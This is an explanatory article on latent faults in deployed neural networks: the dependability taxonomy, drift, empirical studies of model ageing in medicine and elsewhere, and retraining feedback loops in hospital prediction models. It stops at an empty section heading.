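# Latent failures in deployed neural networks: faults that appear after months or years, or only when devices interact

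## What is a latent failure in a trained neural network?

A latent failure in a trained neural network is a failure that results from a weakness the system had before anything went wrong. The weakness is a latent fault as long as it has caused no wrong behaviour. The trigger is whatever eventually brings it out, such as an unusual input, a change in the surroundings or the arrival of another device. The system can appear to work for months or years before that happens. Some failures occur only when two products operate together, even though each is doing what its maker designed it to do.

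A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers feed in examples, such as labeled photographs, and measure how far each output is from the correct one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. The trained weights, rather than any rule a developer wrote, determine how the network tells a cyclist from a pedestrian. Before release, developers test the network on held-out data, which are examples not used in training, and use the share of correct answers to estimate how well it will do on new cases of the same sort. The deployed network consists of the weights, the numerical code that runs them on a chip, the sensors that supply inputs and, in some systems, a stored memory. A fault in any of these can make it fail.

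### From fault to failure

Engineers had terms for delayed failures well before neural networks were widely used. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

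A car might read speed-limit signs with a camera and a neural network that mistakes a 30 for an 80 whenever a sticker covers one corner of the sign. The fault is in the weights from the day training ends. When the car first passes such a sign, the network outputs 80, and the car's state contains an error. If the car checks the reading against a map and discards it, the error causes no failure. If the map is missing or out of date, the car speeds up, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, because intended or accidental redundancy stops them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it. They also note that the chain from fault to error to failure repeats at each level of a system, so the wrong reading is a failure of the sign reader and a fault for the car that contains it.

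In their terms, a fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise, and most internal faults alternate between the two. The dormancy period runs from when a fault enters the system to the first failure it causes, so it includes any times when the fault produced an error that something else caught.

They call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation and elusive if engineers cannot do so reliably. They write that most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive because activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A bare network that always computes the same output from the same input would have solid faults, provided somebody kept the input, which a device in service may well have discarded.

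Avižienis and colleagues use two terms that can mislead readers from machine learning. They call an error latent when nobody has detected it, and they call a failure silent when the system delivers nothing at all. In machine learning, a silent failure is usually a normal-looking output that is wrong and raises no alarm. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

### Where the fault lies in a learned system

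In a conventional program, any difference between the actual and expected output points to a bug, and a programmer can usually find the line of code that caused it. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with deep networks, whose logic lies in the weights between their units rather than in a sequence of written instructions. No such network classifies everything correctly, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that there is a bug.

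It is more useful to think of the fault as the set of inputs and conditions in which the learned function is wrong. Let *z(t)* be the system's input, internal state and surroundings at time *t*, taken together, and let *F* be the set of combinations in which the system does the wrong thing. The system fails at the first time *t* when *z(t)* lies in *F*. If the fault entered at time *t₀*, its dormancy is *t − t₀*. This can happen without any part breaking or wearing out, and without any weight changing.

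Suppose that each use has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in *F*, independently of every other use. A device that runs a thousand times a day will then work for an average of a thousand days before its first failure, and has about a 69 per cent chance of getting through its first year without one. Ten thousand such devices run ten million times a day and fail about ten times a day in total. The owner of one device and the manufacturer of all of them could therefore both be right while describing its reliability very differently. In practice, uses are probably not independent. Snow, a new building or a new type of customer brings a long run of similar inputs, so a device may have no trouble for two years and then fail forty times in a week.

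*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the car industry's functional-safety standard, concludes that learned systems have different faults from ordinary software but fail in much the same way. A fault may lie in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set, but its only effect is to raise the component's error rate, and the result is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software. That is correct for a component viewed from outside. However, an error rate is an average, and whether a fault stays dormant depends on which inputs the network gets wrong and when they occur. For example, two sign readers may each misread one sign in ten thousand. If the first makes its mistakes at random and the second makes all of its mistakes in heavy snow, the second will work perfectly until heavy snow falls.

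In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) classified faults partly from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, then surveyed another 21 developers to check the result. For 13 of the 15 categories, at least half of those developers had experienced such a fault. The sample is small, and people can report only the faults they have run into, so the survey doesn't show how many others lay dormant in the systems they had shipped.

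When nobody has written a full specification, a failure can still be judged against what the system is for. Avižienis and colleagues use this standard rather than the written specification, and they accept that failures "can be subjective and disputable" as a result. The same standard suits a neural network, because its training set is at best a partial description of the job. It also means that *F* has no agreed boundary. Many different networks can fit the same training and test data equally well and still have different regions *F*, which researchers call underspecification. An attacker can also add a region deliberately, and the planted behaviour is called a backdoor.

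### When the failure appears, and what it needs

Hidden failures differ in when they appear, immediately or late, and in how many systems it takes to produce them, one or several. People often confuse these two distinctions, but they are independent, and invented household and workplace examples can illustrate all four combinations.

| | One system is enough | Several systems must operate together |
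|---|---|---|
| **At once** | A new phone's face unlock rejects its owner on the first morning because she wears thick-framed glasses. | A robot vacuum cleaner makes its first night-time round and sets off the burglar alarm. Both products work as described on the box. |
| **Late** | A doorbell camera reports every visitor through summer and autumn, then misses a man in a white coat on the first day of snow. | Two hospital delivery robots, each designed to stop for anything in its path, share a building for a year. A broken lift then sends them into one narrow corridor from opposite ends, and neither moves again. |

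Keeping the questions separate is useful in practice because the remedies differ. A longer trial of the doorbell might well have included snow, but a trial of one delivery robot on its own, however long, would never include an encounter with the other robot in the corridor.

The rows are based on when the first failure happens, not when somebody notices it. If the doorbell had been missing people in pale coats since the week it was installed, and the owner found out only in winter, the failure would still count as immediate. The literature does not always make this distinction clear. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) defines fault latency in one sentence as either the time from a fault's occurrence to the resulting error or the time from its occurrence to its removal. For a silent failure, these two times can be very different.

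The right-hand column covers interaction failures, in which every device meets its own specification. If one device breaks its specification and passes a bad result to the next, the first device is at fault and the failure has only spread. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, which reveals a fault in the specification. On that reading, the two robots' fault is an omission, since neither specification covers an obstacle that is itself waiting. The choice of column also depends on where one draws the system boundary, so treating the hospital's whole fleet as a single system moves the example one column to the left. The natural boundary is around each product that has its own specification, because people buy, test and repair these products separately.

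### Where the idea comes from

Both questions have a history outside computing. The psychologist James Reason worked mainly on the delay and the sociologist Charles Perrow on the combination.

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, studied disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor. He distinguished active failures, which are slips by pilots and control-room staff that do immediate harm, from latent failures, which are decisions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time until a local trigger completes the sequence, such as the unusually cold night before the Challenger launch. Each disaster happened only because all of its causes combined. He compared latent failures to pathogens resident in a body, and cited an industry analysis of 180 events reported from nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984, which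 found that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the 387 root causes.

By 2000, Reason was calling these weaknesses latent conditions. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) uses his well-known comparison of a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up. He was also more confident by then, writing that latent conditions can be identified and remedied before an accident. Ten years earlier he had warned that the pathogen metaphor would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only in hindsight. That warning applies with some force to neural networks. An inspector can find an unreliable alarm or an unworkable procedure by looking for it, but has very little to examine in a region of inputs that nobody has tried.

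Perrow's theory came out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that four failures combined there. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. He called such events system accidents and held that they are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both interactively complex (their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned) and tightly coupled (trouble spreads before anyone can step in). The encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents* gives a smaller example, in which two components fail and together start a fire and silence the fire alarm.

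Reason counts Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl as examples of latent failure, but Perrow denies that any of them was a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. So a long delay before a failure appears is not evidence that an unforeseeable interaction caused it.

Perrow's accidents also start with components that fail, and the delivery robots did not fail. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can also result when working components interact unsafely. They also find Perrow too pessimistic, arguing that he considers redundancy the only engineering remedy when designers can often remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. This is a little harsh, since his own policy advice includes redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and less tightly coupled. But their point about working components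 is the one that applies to networked devices.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM estimated how long software faults stay dormant. He studied faults in the company's large conventional programs and modelled each as a random process with its own rate. More than 60 per cent were so rare that each would be expected to cause a failure only once in thousands of years of use. A program could contain thousands of such faults and still be acceptably reliable, but their rates add up. If a fault causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average, it will cause about one failure a year across 5,000 installations. A single installation with 5,000 such faults will also fail about once a year.

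Adams concluded that most of these faults are not worth looking for. Nearly all the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a small number of high-rate defects that users found early, and every repair carried some risk of introducing a new defect. For code that had already seen hundreds of months of use, the typical user did better to fix most defects only after they appeared. The faults Adams studied were separate defects in written code, and a programmer could in principle remove each one on its own. Faults in a network cannot be removed this cleanly, because the same weights serve many inputs, and retraining that repairs one part of *F* may create another.

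## Why can an unchanged network work for a year and then start to fail?

A network whose weights never change can still become less accurate because the world around it changes. Data drift, a change over time in the inputs the network receives, can bring more of them into the region *F*, where the network was already wrong. Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and the correct output, changes *F* itself, because some answers that used to be right become wrong. Using an AI agent with a stored memory can also cause drift.

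### Data drift and concept drift in numbers

Suppose a recycling plant installs a network to tell glass bottles from plastic ones. The network misclassifies 1 per cent of clear bottles and 20 per cent of dark ones. At first, 95 per cent of the bottles are clear, so the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1 per cent plus 0.05 × 20 per cent, or just under 2 per cent. Three years later, dark bottles make up 40 per cent, and the error rate is 0.6 × 1 per cent plus 0.4 × 20 per cent, or 8.6 per cent. Because of this change in the mix of bottles, called data drift, the network makes mistakes more than four times as often, although it classifies each bottle exactly as it did before.

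As an example of concept drift, suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate how many emergency patients will need a bed. For patients with a certain combination of age, complaint and urgency, the network estimates a 20 per cent chance of admission, and the hospital does admit 20 in every 100. The hospital then opens a short-stay ward and starts to admit 35 in every 100 of these patients. The inputs haven't changed, so the network still predicts 20 beds for every 100 patients, which is 15 too few.

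*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, also lists label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but the patients who have it look the same as before. Its example is a model from a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, which would underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20 per cent do. The overall odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds rise by the same factor. If the model estimates a patient's risk at 20 per cent, the actual risk is 36 per cent.

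Label shift is also concept drift in the sense used here, since the same inputs now go with a different probability. Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so the order of patients by risk stays the same. A model can therefore rank patients as well as before while all its probabilities are too low, and a test that measures only ranking will not reveal the problem.

### The experiment on ageing models

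In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) presented what they called the first analysis of AI "aging". They defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained on current data and measured how its error grew with age.

The study used 32 datasets from four industries. Two came from weather records for Basel, four from a hospital's outpatient facilities, 15 from US airports and 11 from share prices. The models had to predict the next day's temperature or humidity, a patient's wait, a flight's delay or the next day's closing price. Four kinds of model were tried on each dataset. Ridge regression fits a linear formula and penalises large coefficients. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The fourth was a small multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind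 of layered neural network.

For each of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random release date *t₀* and trained the model on the year of data before it. It then measured the mean squared error (MSE) on test data from around the release date, and again on data from *dT* days later, with *dT* also chosen at random. The result was the relative error:

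*E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)*

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at release, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted this ratio against the model's age and drew curves for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They kept only models that predicted well at release. They also chose datasets in which the target variable had no abrupt changes, because a model's failure is more worrying when nothing looks unusual.

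Performance degraded in 91 per cent of the pairings, or about 116 of the 128. In some, the error rose gradually, at a linear rate or slower, and occasionally fell for a time. In others, it stayed low for a long period and then rose sharply. In a third group, the median error stayed reasonable while the gap between the best and worst quarters of the results widened, so anyone tracking only the median would miss the problem.

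The 91 per cent figure is widely cited but needs careful interpretation. Vela and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for counting a pairing as degraded, so the figure may include both slight rises in error and collapses in performance. They also chose the 32 datasets rather than sampling them from products in use. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for pathology departments, likewise notes that the figure does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

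Vela and colleagues compared the dense bands of likely errors in some of their plots to the strange attractors of chaos theory. The comparison is loose because each point came from a separate model with its own training date. The bands therefore do not show that any single model jumps between states.

### Does drift explain the sudden breakdowns?

Vela and colleagues describe a neural network that was accurate for about a year and then began to fail badly. A ridge regression model trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate throughout. From this and similar cases, they conclude that degradation is "a completely different phenomenon" from drift and that its causes lie in the models.

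Drift alone does not determine whether a model fails. The comparison also rules out the explanation that the later data were simply harder to predict, because the ridge model should then have done worse too.

But it does not follow that the network could have failed without drift. Write *f* for the trained model, *L* for the error on one case and *pₜ(x, y)* for the probability of meeting input *x* with correct output *y* at time *t*. The expected error is then:

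*R(t) = Σ pₜ(x, y) · L(f(x), y)*

where the sum runs over all possible cases. Neither *f* nor *L* changes after release. Apart from chance variation between test samples, the only thing that can move *R(t)* is *pₜ*, and a change in *pₜ* is what drift means. How much a given change matters depends on *f*, and because of underspecification two equally accurate models can respond to it very differently. Outside the range of its training data, ridge regression simply extends its linear formula, which may happen to be about right, whereas a network's output there can bend in ways that nothing in training constrained.

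This explanation remains quite plausible given how the experiment screened for drift. Vela and colleagues checked the target variable for abrupt changes, which is little evidence against gradual changes in the target, or changes in the inputs and in their relation to the target. The dataset also seems to be one of the weather records, in which they note significant seasonal shifts. They report no comparison of the inputs before and after the network broke down.

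They also argue that random release dates minimise the effect of drift. Random dates stop any single event from dominating the results but do not remove a steady trend. If the correct output for the same input rises by one unit a year, every two-year-old model's output will be two units too low, whether the model dates from 2012 or 2017.

Elsewhere the paper states more carefully, and correctly, that drift can trigger degradation without entirely explaining it. The latent fault is the network's poor behaviour on cases that were rare or absent in training. An engineer who measures only drift will not know whether the model is about to fail, because some models tolerate a good deal of it.

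### Failures that come round every year

Vela and colleagues found a 365-day cycle in the errors of models for flight delays and hospital waits, even though the original data had no obvious seasonal pattern and the models predicted less than an hour ahead. They suggest that hidden variables, such as seasonal activity, caused the cycle.

Part of the cycle may come from measuring error as a ratio to the error at release. If a model's error is always 4 in winter and 1 in summer, the ratio will be 4 six months after a summer release and ¼ six months after a winter release. At twelve months it will be 1 again. The plot will have an annual cycle even though the model has not degraded.

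In a second comparison, Vela and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, and its errors became much more periodic and reached higher peaks. Data from spring alone contains no examples of autumn weather. Such a failure can mislead the people who run the system, because it goes away by itself when the season changes.

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for analysing such shifts, uses seasonal changes in the incidence of disease as its example of label shift. A model trained on a full year of data might still go wrong in an unusually bad winter.

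### Do more accurate networks age faster?

The 2022 experiment used small networks, and each task was to predict a single number. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) studied the same question in networks that classify images and text. Their image task used 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the network had to predict each student's recorded sex. They trained each network design on all the portraits up to a cut-off year, tested it on later years, and repeated this for many cut-offs.

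The larger convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of the image, were the most accurate design. They scored about 92.8 per cent on the period they were trained through and about 79 per cent on later years, a loss of about 14 points. The smallest multilayer perceptron, whose design takes no account of which pixels are neighbours, was the least accurate and lost 7 points, falling from 69.3 to 62.3 per cent. Holzinger and Colletti also used networks that others had pretrained on large image collections, replacing only the final layer. These lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

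Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate in one period are also the first to go out of date. Maps of the most important pixels showed that a convolutional network relied mainly on the eyes, while the perceptron used the whole frame, including the background. Hairstyles, clothing and image quality all changed over the century.

The conclusion depends on how the loss is measured, though. Guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy here, so the perceptron started only 19 points above guessing, and it lost 36 per cent of that margin. The convolutional networks lost about 32 per cent of theirs. They also remained far more accurate on average in later years, although every design was close to guessing on the longest gaps. It is safer to conclude that a buyer cannot tell from a high score at release how long that score will last.

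Results on text were mixed. When predicting star ratings from product reviews, networks that read the words in order had the lowest error at first, but their error later rose the most. When sorting scientific papers by subject, all the designs trained for the task were about equally accurate and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti did not match the designs for size, and on the portraits the smallest versions often degraded less than the larger ones, so size may explain part of the difference between designs.

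Language models of equal size can also differ in how well they handle text newer than their training data. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) compared an ordinary model, which predicts each word from the words before it, with a diffusion model, which fills in masked words anywhere in a passage. Both had 220 million weights and were trained on the same text, published in 2023. The diffusion model was slightly worse on held-out text from that collection but better on web text from early 2024. It needed 16 times as much computation to reach these results. The newer text also came from a different collection, so the two tests differed in more than date.

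### How fast clinical models age

Medicine is one of the better places to measure how networks age, because hospitals keep dated records of both predictions and outcomes. The two kinds of accuracy that matter are ranking and calibration. Researchers usually measure ranking by the AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual rates, so that, for example, 20 per cent of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the outcome.

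Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, studied 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model combined two neural networks with decision trees and logistic regression, and estimated each child's chance of admission from what staff recorded on arrival. They tested it on past records in date order, as if it had been in use. For each day, they added up the chances and compared the total with the number of children the hospital admitted.

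The model was not retrained after its first year of data, and its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average daily error rose from 2.73 beds to 10.6, in a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. Most of the decline came after January 2022, when Western Australia had its largest number of COVID-19 cases, so the model had worked for well over two years before its predictions became much worse. It then predicted too few admissions. The share of children admitted had risen by less than one and a half percentage points since the training year, which would account for only two or three beds a day. The rest must have come from changes in the inputs or in how they related to admission.

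The same group found a similar pattern at a general hospital in Perth. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model, which is not a neural network, on visits from 2016 and 2017. Over the next six years, its daily error averaged 7.42 beds, compared with almost zero in training. Anyone who followed only the AUROC would have concluded that the model was improving, because it averaged 0.875 over those years, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the training period.

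Both studies replayed old records, whereas *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in live clinical use for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds during that time. The calibration slope in the table should be 1. A lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

| System | AUROC: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
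|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Radiology risk score | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within months while the ranking barely changed. The radiology system is closer to an exception, since its AUROC fell more than that of any other system and its calibration slope held up best. Kopanitsa also found that poor calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not yet arrived, than with changes in patient demographics. This is still data drift, but it comes from how the hospital fills in its records rather than from who its patients are. The evidence is observational and comes from one organisation and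 one author, and the systems are anonymous, so the study needs repeating elsewhere.

A large drop in performance can also be uneven across conditions. *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection* describes a neural network that detects heart conditions from electrocardiograms. Its average AUROC was 0.845 on ordinary test data and 0.715 on the newest tenth of the recordings. It still scored 0.969 on normal recordings and 0.862 on atrial fibrillation, which are common and have stable patterns. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.923 to 0.906, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed most of the decline.

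Other models have held steady for much longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested tree-based models that predict intensive-care deaths in Hong Kong, using patients from 2018. A model trained only on 2008 data reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data and 0.881, the best result, for one trained on 2013 data. Guan and colleagues summarise a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records in Maryland, where models that predict deaths in hospital remained useful for more than a year, then gradually declined. They also cite work on kidney-injury models whose ranking stayed stable for nine years while their calibration drifted. The Hong Kong result concerns only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks were still correct.

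Some changes that people call drift don't belong here. Guan and colleagues also mention that GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5 per cent of a set of radiology questions when researchers repeated them months later. This does not show that an unchanged network had aged, because a company can update a model it hosts, and such models often pick their words partly at random.

### What slows the decline

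The obvious remedy is to retrain on newer data, and the Perth studies give some indication of how often to do so. At the children's hospital, the daily error averaged 2.57 beds over five years with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining gave an error of 2.73 beds, which was not significantly worse, and used a quarter of the computation. The error was 4.08 beds with yearly retraining and 7.69 with no retraining. Ranking performance was again a poor guide to the size of the error. The AUROC was 0.843 with both weekly retraining and retraining every three years, but the error with the three-year schedule was 5.86 beds.

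The general hospital needed less frequent retraining. Retraining twice a year worked as well as retraining every quarter, and either schedule reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, though it still rose slowly over the years. Each retraining used all the earlier records, and Williams and colleagues note that a recent change may therefore make up too little of the training data. Vela and colleagues describe the same dilemma, since a short history can miss a season but a long one includes outdated data.

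Another approach is to allow for drift when building the model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADAPT, a method for predicting suicide risk from health records. ADAPT first fits a separate logistic regression, a simple linear model, to each year of data. It then considers mixtures of these models and keeps the ones that still work reasonably well on current patients, as stand-ins for possible future conditions. Finally, it picks the model whose worst result across that set is the least bad.

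Xiong and colleagues measured ageing against a model trained in the same year as the test data:

*A = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)*

If a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.75, the old model has lost 0.05 of the 0.30 by which the new one beats guessing, or about 17 per cent. Both models are tested on the same patients, so a hard year lowers both scores, which avoids a weakness of the 2022 measure. In the records of a large Boston hospital group, the average loss over eight-year gaps was more than 17 per cent for models fitted to a single year, 12.1 per cent for models fitted to all the earlier data together, and 7.65 per cent for ADAPT. The period included a change in the national system of diagnostic codes and the start of the pandemic. By the same measure, the oldest Hong Kong model had lost only about 7 per cent against the newest, without any special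 method. How fast a model ages therefore depends heavily on what it predicts and where.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT assumes the future will resemble some mixture of the past, so an event with no precedent could still make it fail. Another method they tested lost even less performance with age, but mainly because it was mediocre from the start.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that the evidence for automated retraining comes largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic-data studies, with little from live use. A simulation can miss the difficulties of live retraining. Somebody has to supply the correct answers for recent cases, and in Kopanitsa's outpatient system a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks, a delay that also limits monitoring. Retraining can also make a network forget some of what it had learned, which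 is known as catastrophic forgetting, and Guan and colleagues warn that it may forget what it learned about rare conditions and small groups of patients.

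## How can a system's own use bring on its later failure?

Normal use of a deployed system can gradually cause some of the changes that later make it fail, even if the world would otherwise have stayed the same. For example, when a hospital's model raises an alarm, staff treat the patient, the treatment changes what goes into the medical records, and the hospital retrains the model on those records. Similarly, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) may keep adding notes to its memory until it starts to pick out the wrong one.

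### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the predicted outcome. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) traces a line of machine-learning work on such predictions to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. Some predictions are self-fulfilling, as when a forecast of higher oil prices sets off a rush to buy. Pricing programs that adapt to one another can have similar effects. Other predictions are self-defeating, as when a warning leads people to remove the danger. A rain forecast is neither, because it does not affect whether it rains.

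*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats the effect as a distribution shift that deployment itself causes. The probability of meeting input *x* with correct output *y* then depends on the model *f*, so it can be written *p(x, y | f)*. The expected error, known as the performative risk, is then:

*PR(f) = Σ p(x, y | f) · L(f(x), y)*

where *L* is again the error on one case. A developer who fits a better *f* to today's records reduces the error on those records, but using the new model may change the probabilities. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model again. Repeated retraining can settle on such a model when outcomes respond only weakly to the predictions. When they respond strongly, it may never settle.

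### How a sepsis alarm can fall silent

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can lead to septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same early warning signs, and 40 per cent of them go into shock unless staff treat them early. A model trained on these patients' records gives each new patient with the same signs a 40 per cent risk. It raises an alarm at 20 per cent or more. Staff respond to every alarm, and early treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases, so 100 patients a year go into shock instead of 400. The new records link the same warning signs to a 10 per cent risk.

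If the hospital retrains on the latest year alone, the new model estimates 10 per cent and raises no alarm. Staff who have come to rely on the alarm no longer treat these patients early, and 400 go into shock. The next retraining brings the alarm back, and the one after that removes it. No estimate is stable, because any estimate of 20 per cent or more leads to a rate of 10 per cent, and any lower estimate leads to a rate of 40 per cent.

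The failure takes longer to appear if the hospital keeps all its records, starting with the year before it introduced the alarm. After one year of use the average rate is 25 per cent, after two it is 20, and after three it is 17.5. The alarm therefore works for three years and stops sounding in the fourth. A test on held-out records would not catch this, since those records also average 17.5 per cent. The latent fault is in the retraining procedure, which treats the records as if they showed what happens to patients without an alarm.

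Boeken and colleagues call the resulting gap performative bias, the risk seen while the system is in use minus the risk without it, which here is 10 minus 40, or −30 percentage points. They simulated a similar loop in which staff prevent every bad outcome that the model rates as more likely than not. They report that bad outcomes fell from about 50 per cent to about 3 per cent, although the formula they print implies a fall only to about 22 per cent. Either way, a model retrained on the improved results underestimated the risk, and outcomes got worse again.

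A hospital that never retrains avoids this failure but may abandon a good model. In the example, the original model predicts 400 cases of shock and staff record 100, so it appears to overestimate the risk fourfold. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the models that prompt the best treatment may seem the least accurate. This makes the evidence on ageing harder to interpret. The live sepsis system that Kopanitsa followed increasingly overestimated high risks, which Kopanitsa linked mainly to missing inputs. Successful treatment could produce the same pattern, and calibration figures alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

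A hospital should not aim for accuracy above all, either. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however much the predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The invented hospital could achieve accuracy by giving every patient an estimate very close to 20 per cent, with a random two-thirds of the estimates just high enough to raise the alarm. About 67 of the treated patients and 133 of the others would go into shock. The total of 200 in 1,000 would match the predictions, but it would be twice as many as with the original, less accurate system.

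Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice because the model seems to improve. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a group of transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival, and the hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose chance is below 10 per cent. Those patients die without it. After retraining, the model gives such patients no chance of survival, even if better equipment could by then save some of them.

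### The simulation of intensive-care models

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated three such situations using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. For the first two situations, they set each model to catch 90 per cent of the patients who had the outcome (a sensitivity of 90 per cent) and compared the models' specificity, the share of the remaining patients for whom a model correctly raised no alarm.

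In the first scenario, a model that predicts death was retrained once after deployment and lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes these figures as shares of the original specificity. If so, a model that started at 80 per cent would fall to about 49 per cent in the worst case, and false alarms would rise from 20 to 51 per 100 patients who were not going to die.

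This probably happens because patients whom the model helped to save enter the records as survivors, although they had the same signs as patients who died. The signs then distinguish the two groups less well. A model that must still catch 90 per cent of deaths raises more false alarms, whereas the sepsis model above missed patients instead because its alarm threshold was fixed. A hospital could see the same damage as too many alarms or too few, depending on how it sets the threshold.

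In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later built one that predicts death. The later model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths it would have caused, so using the first model had changed the records for an outcome it did not predict. The developers of the second model might not know that the first had been in use.

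In the third scenario, an interaction failure, the hospital used both models at the same time without retraining either, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1 to 28 per cent. Staff who act on one prediction change the patient's condition, which leaves the other prediction out of date. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* notes that new measurements would be needed before each prediction, and that these can be costly or impractical.

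Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. Their simulation supports a weaker claim than Vaid's statement to the University of Michigan that a naively deployed model can "eventually render itself useless". The losses ranged from slight to severe depending on assumptions about treatment and staff behaviour, which the researchers acknowledge hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data.

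Still, the simulation shows a gap in the evidence that frequent retraining keeps models accurate. The Perth studies replayed old records, which could not contain this kind of feedback because nobody had acted on the predictions.

### How strong is the loop in real hospitals?

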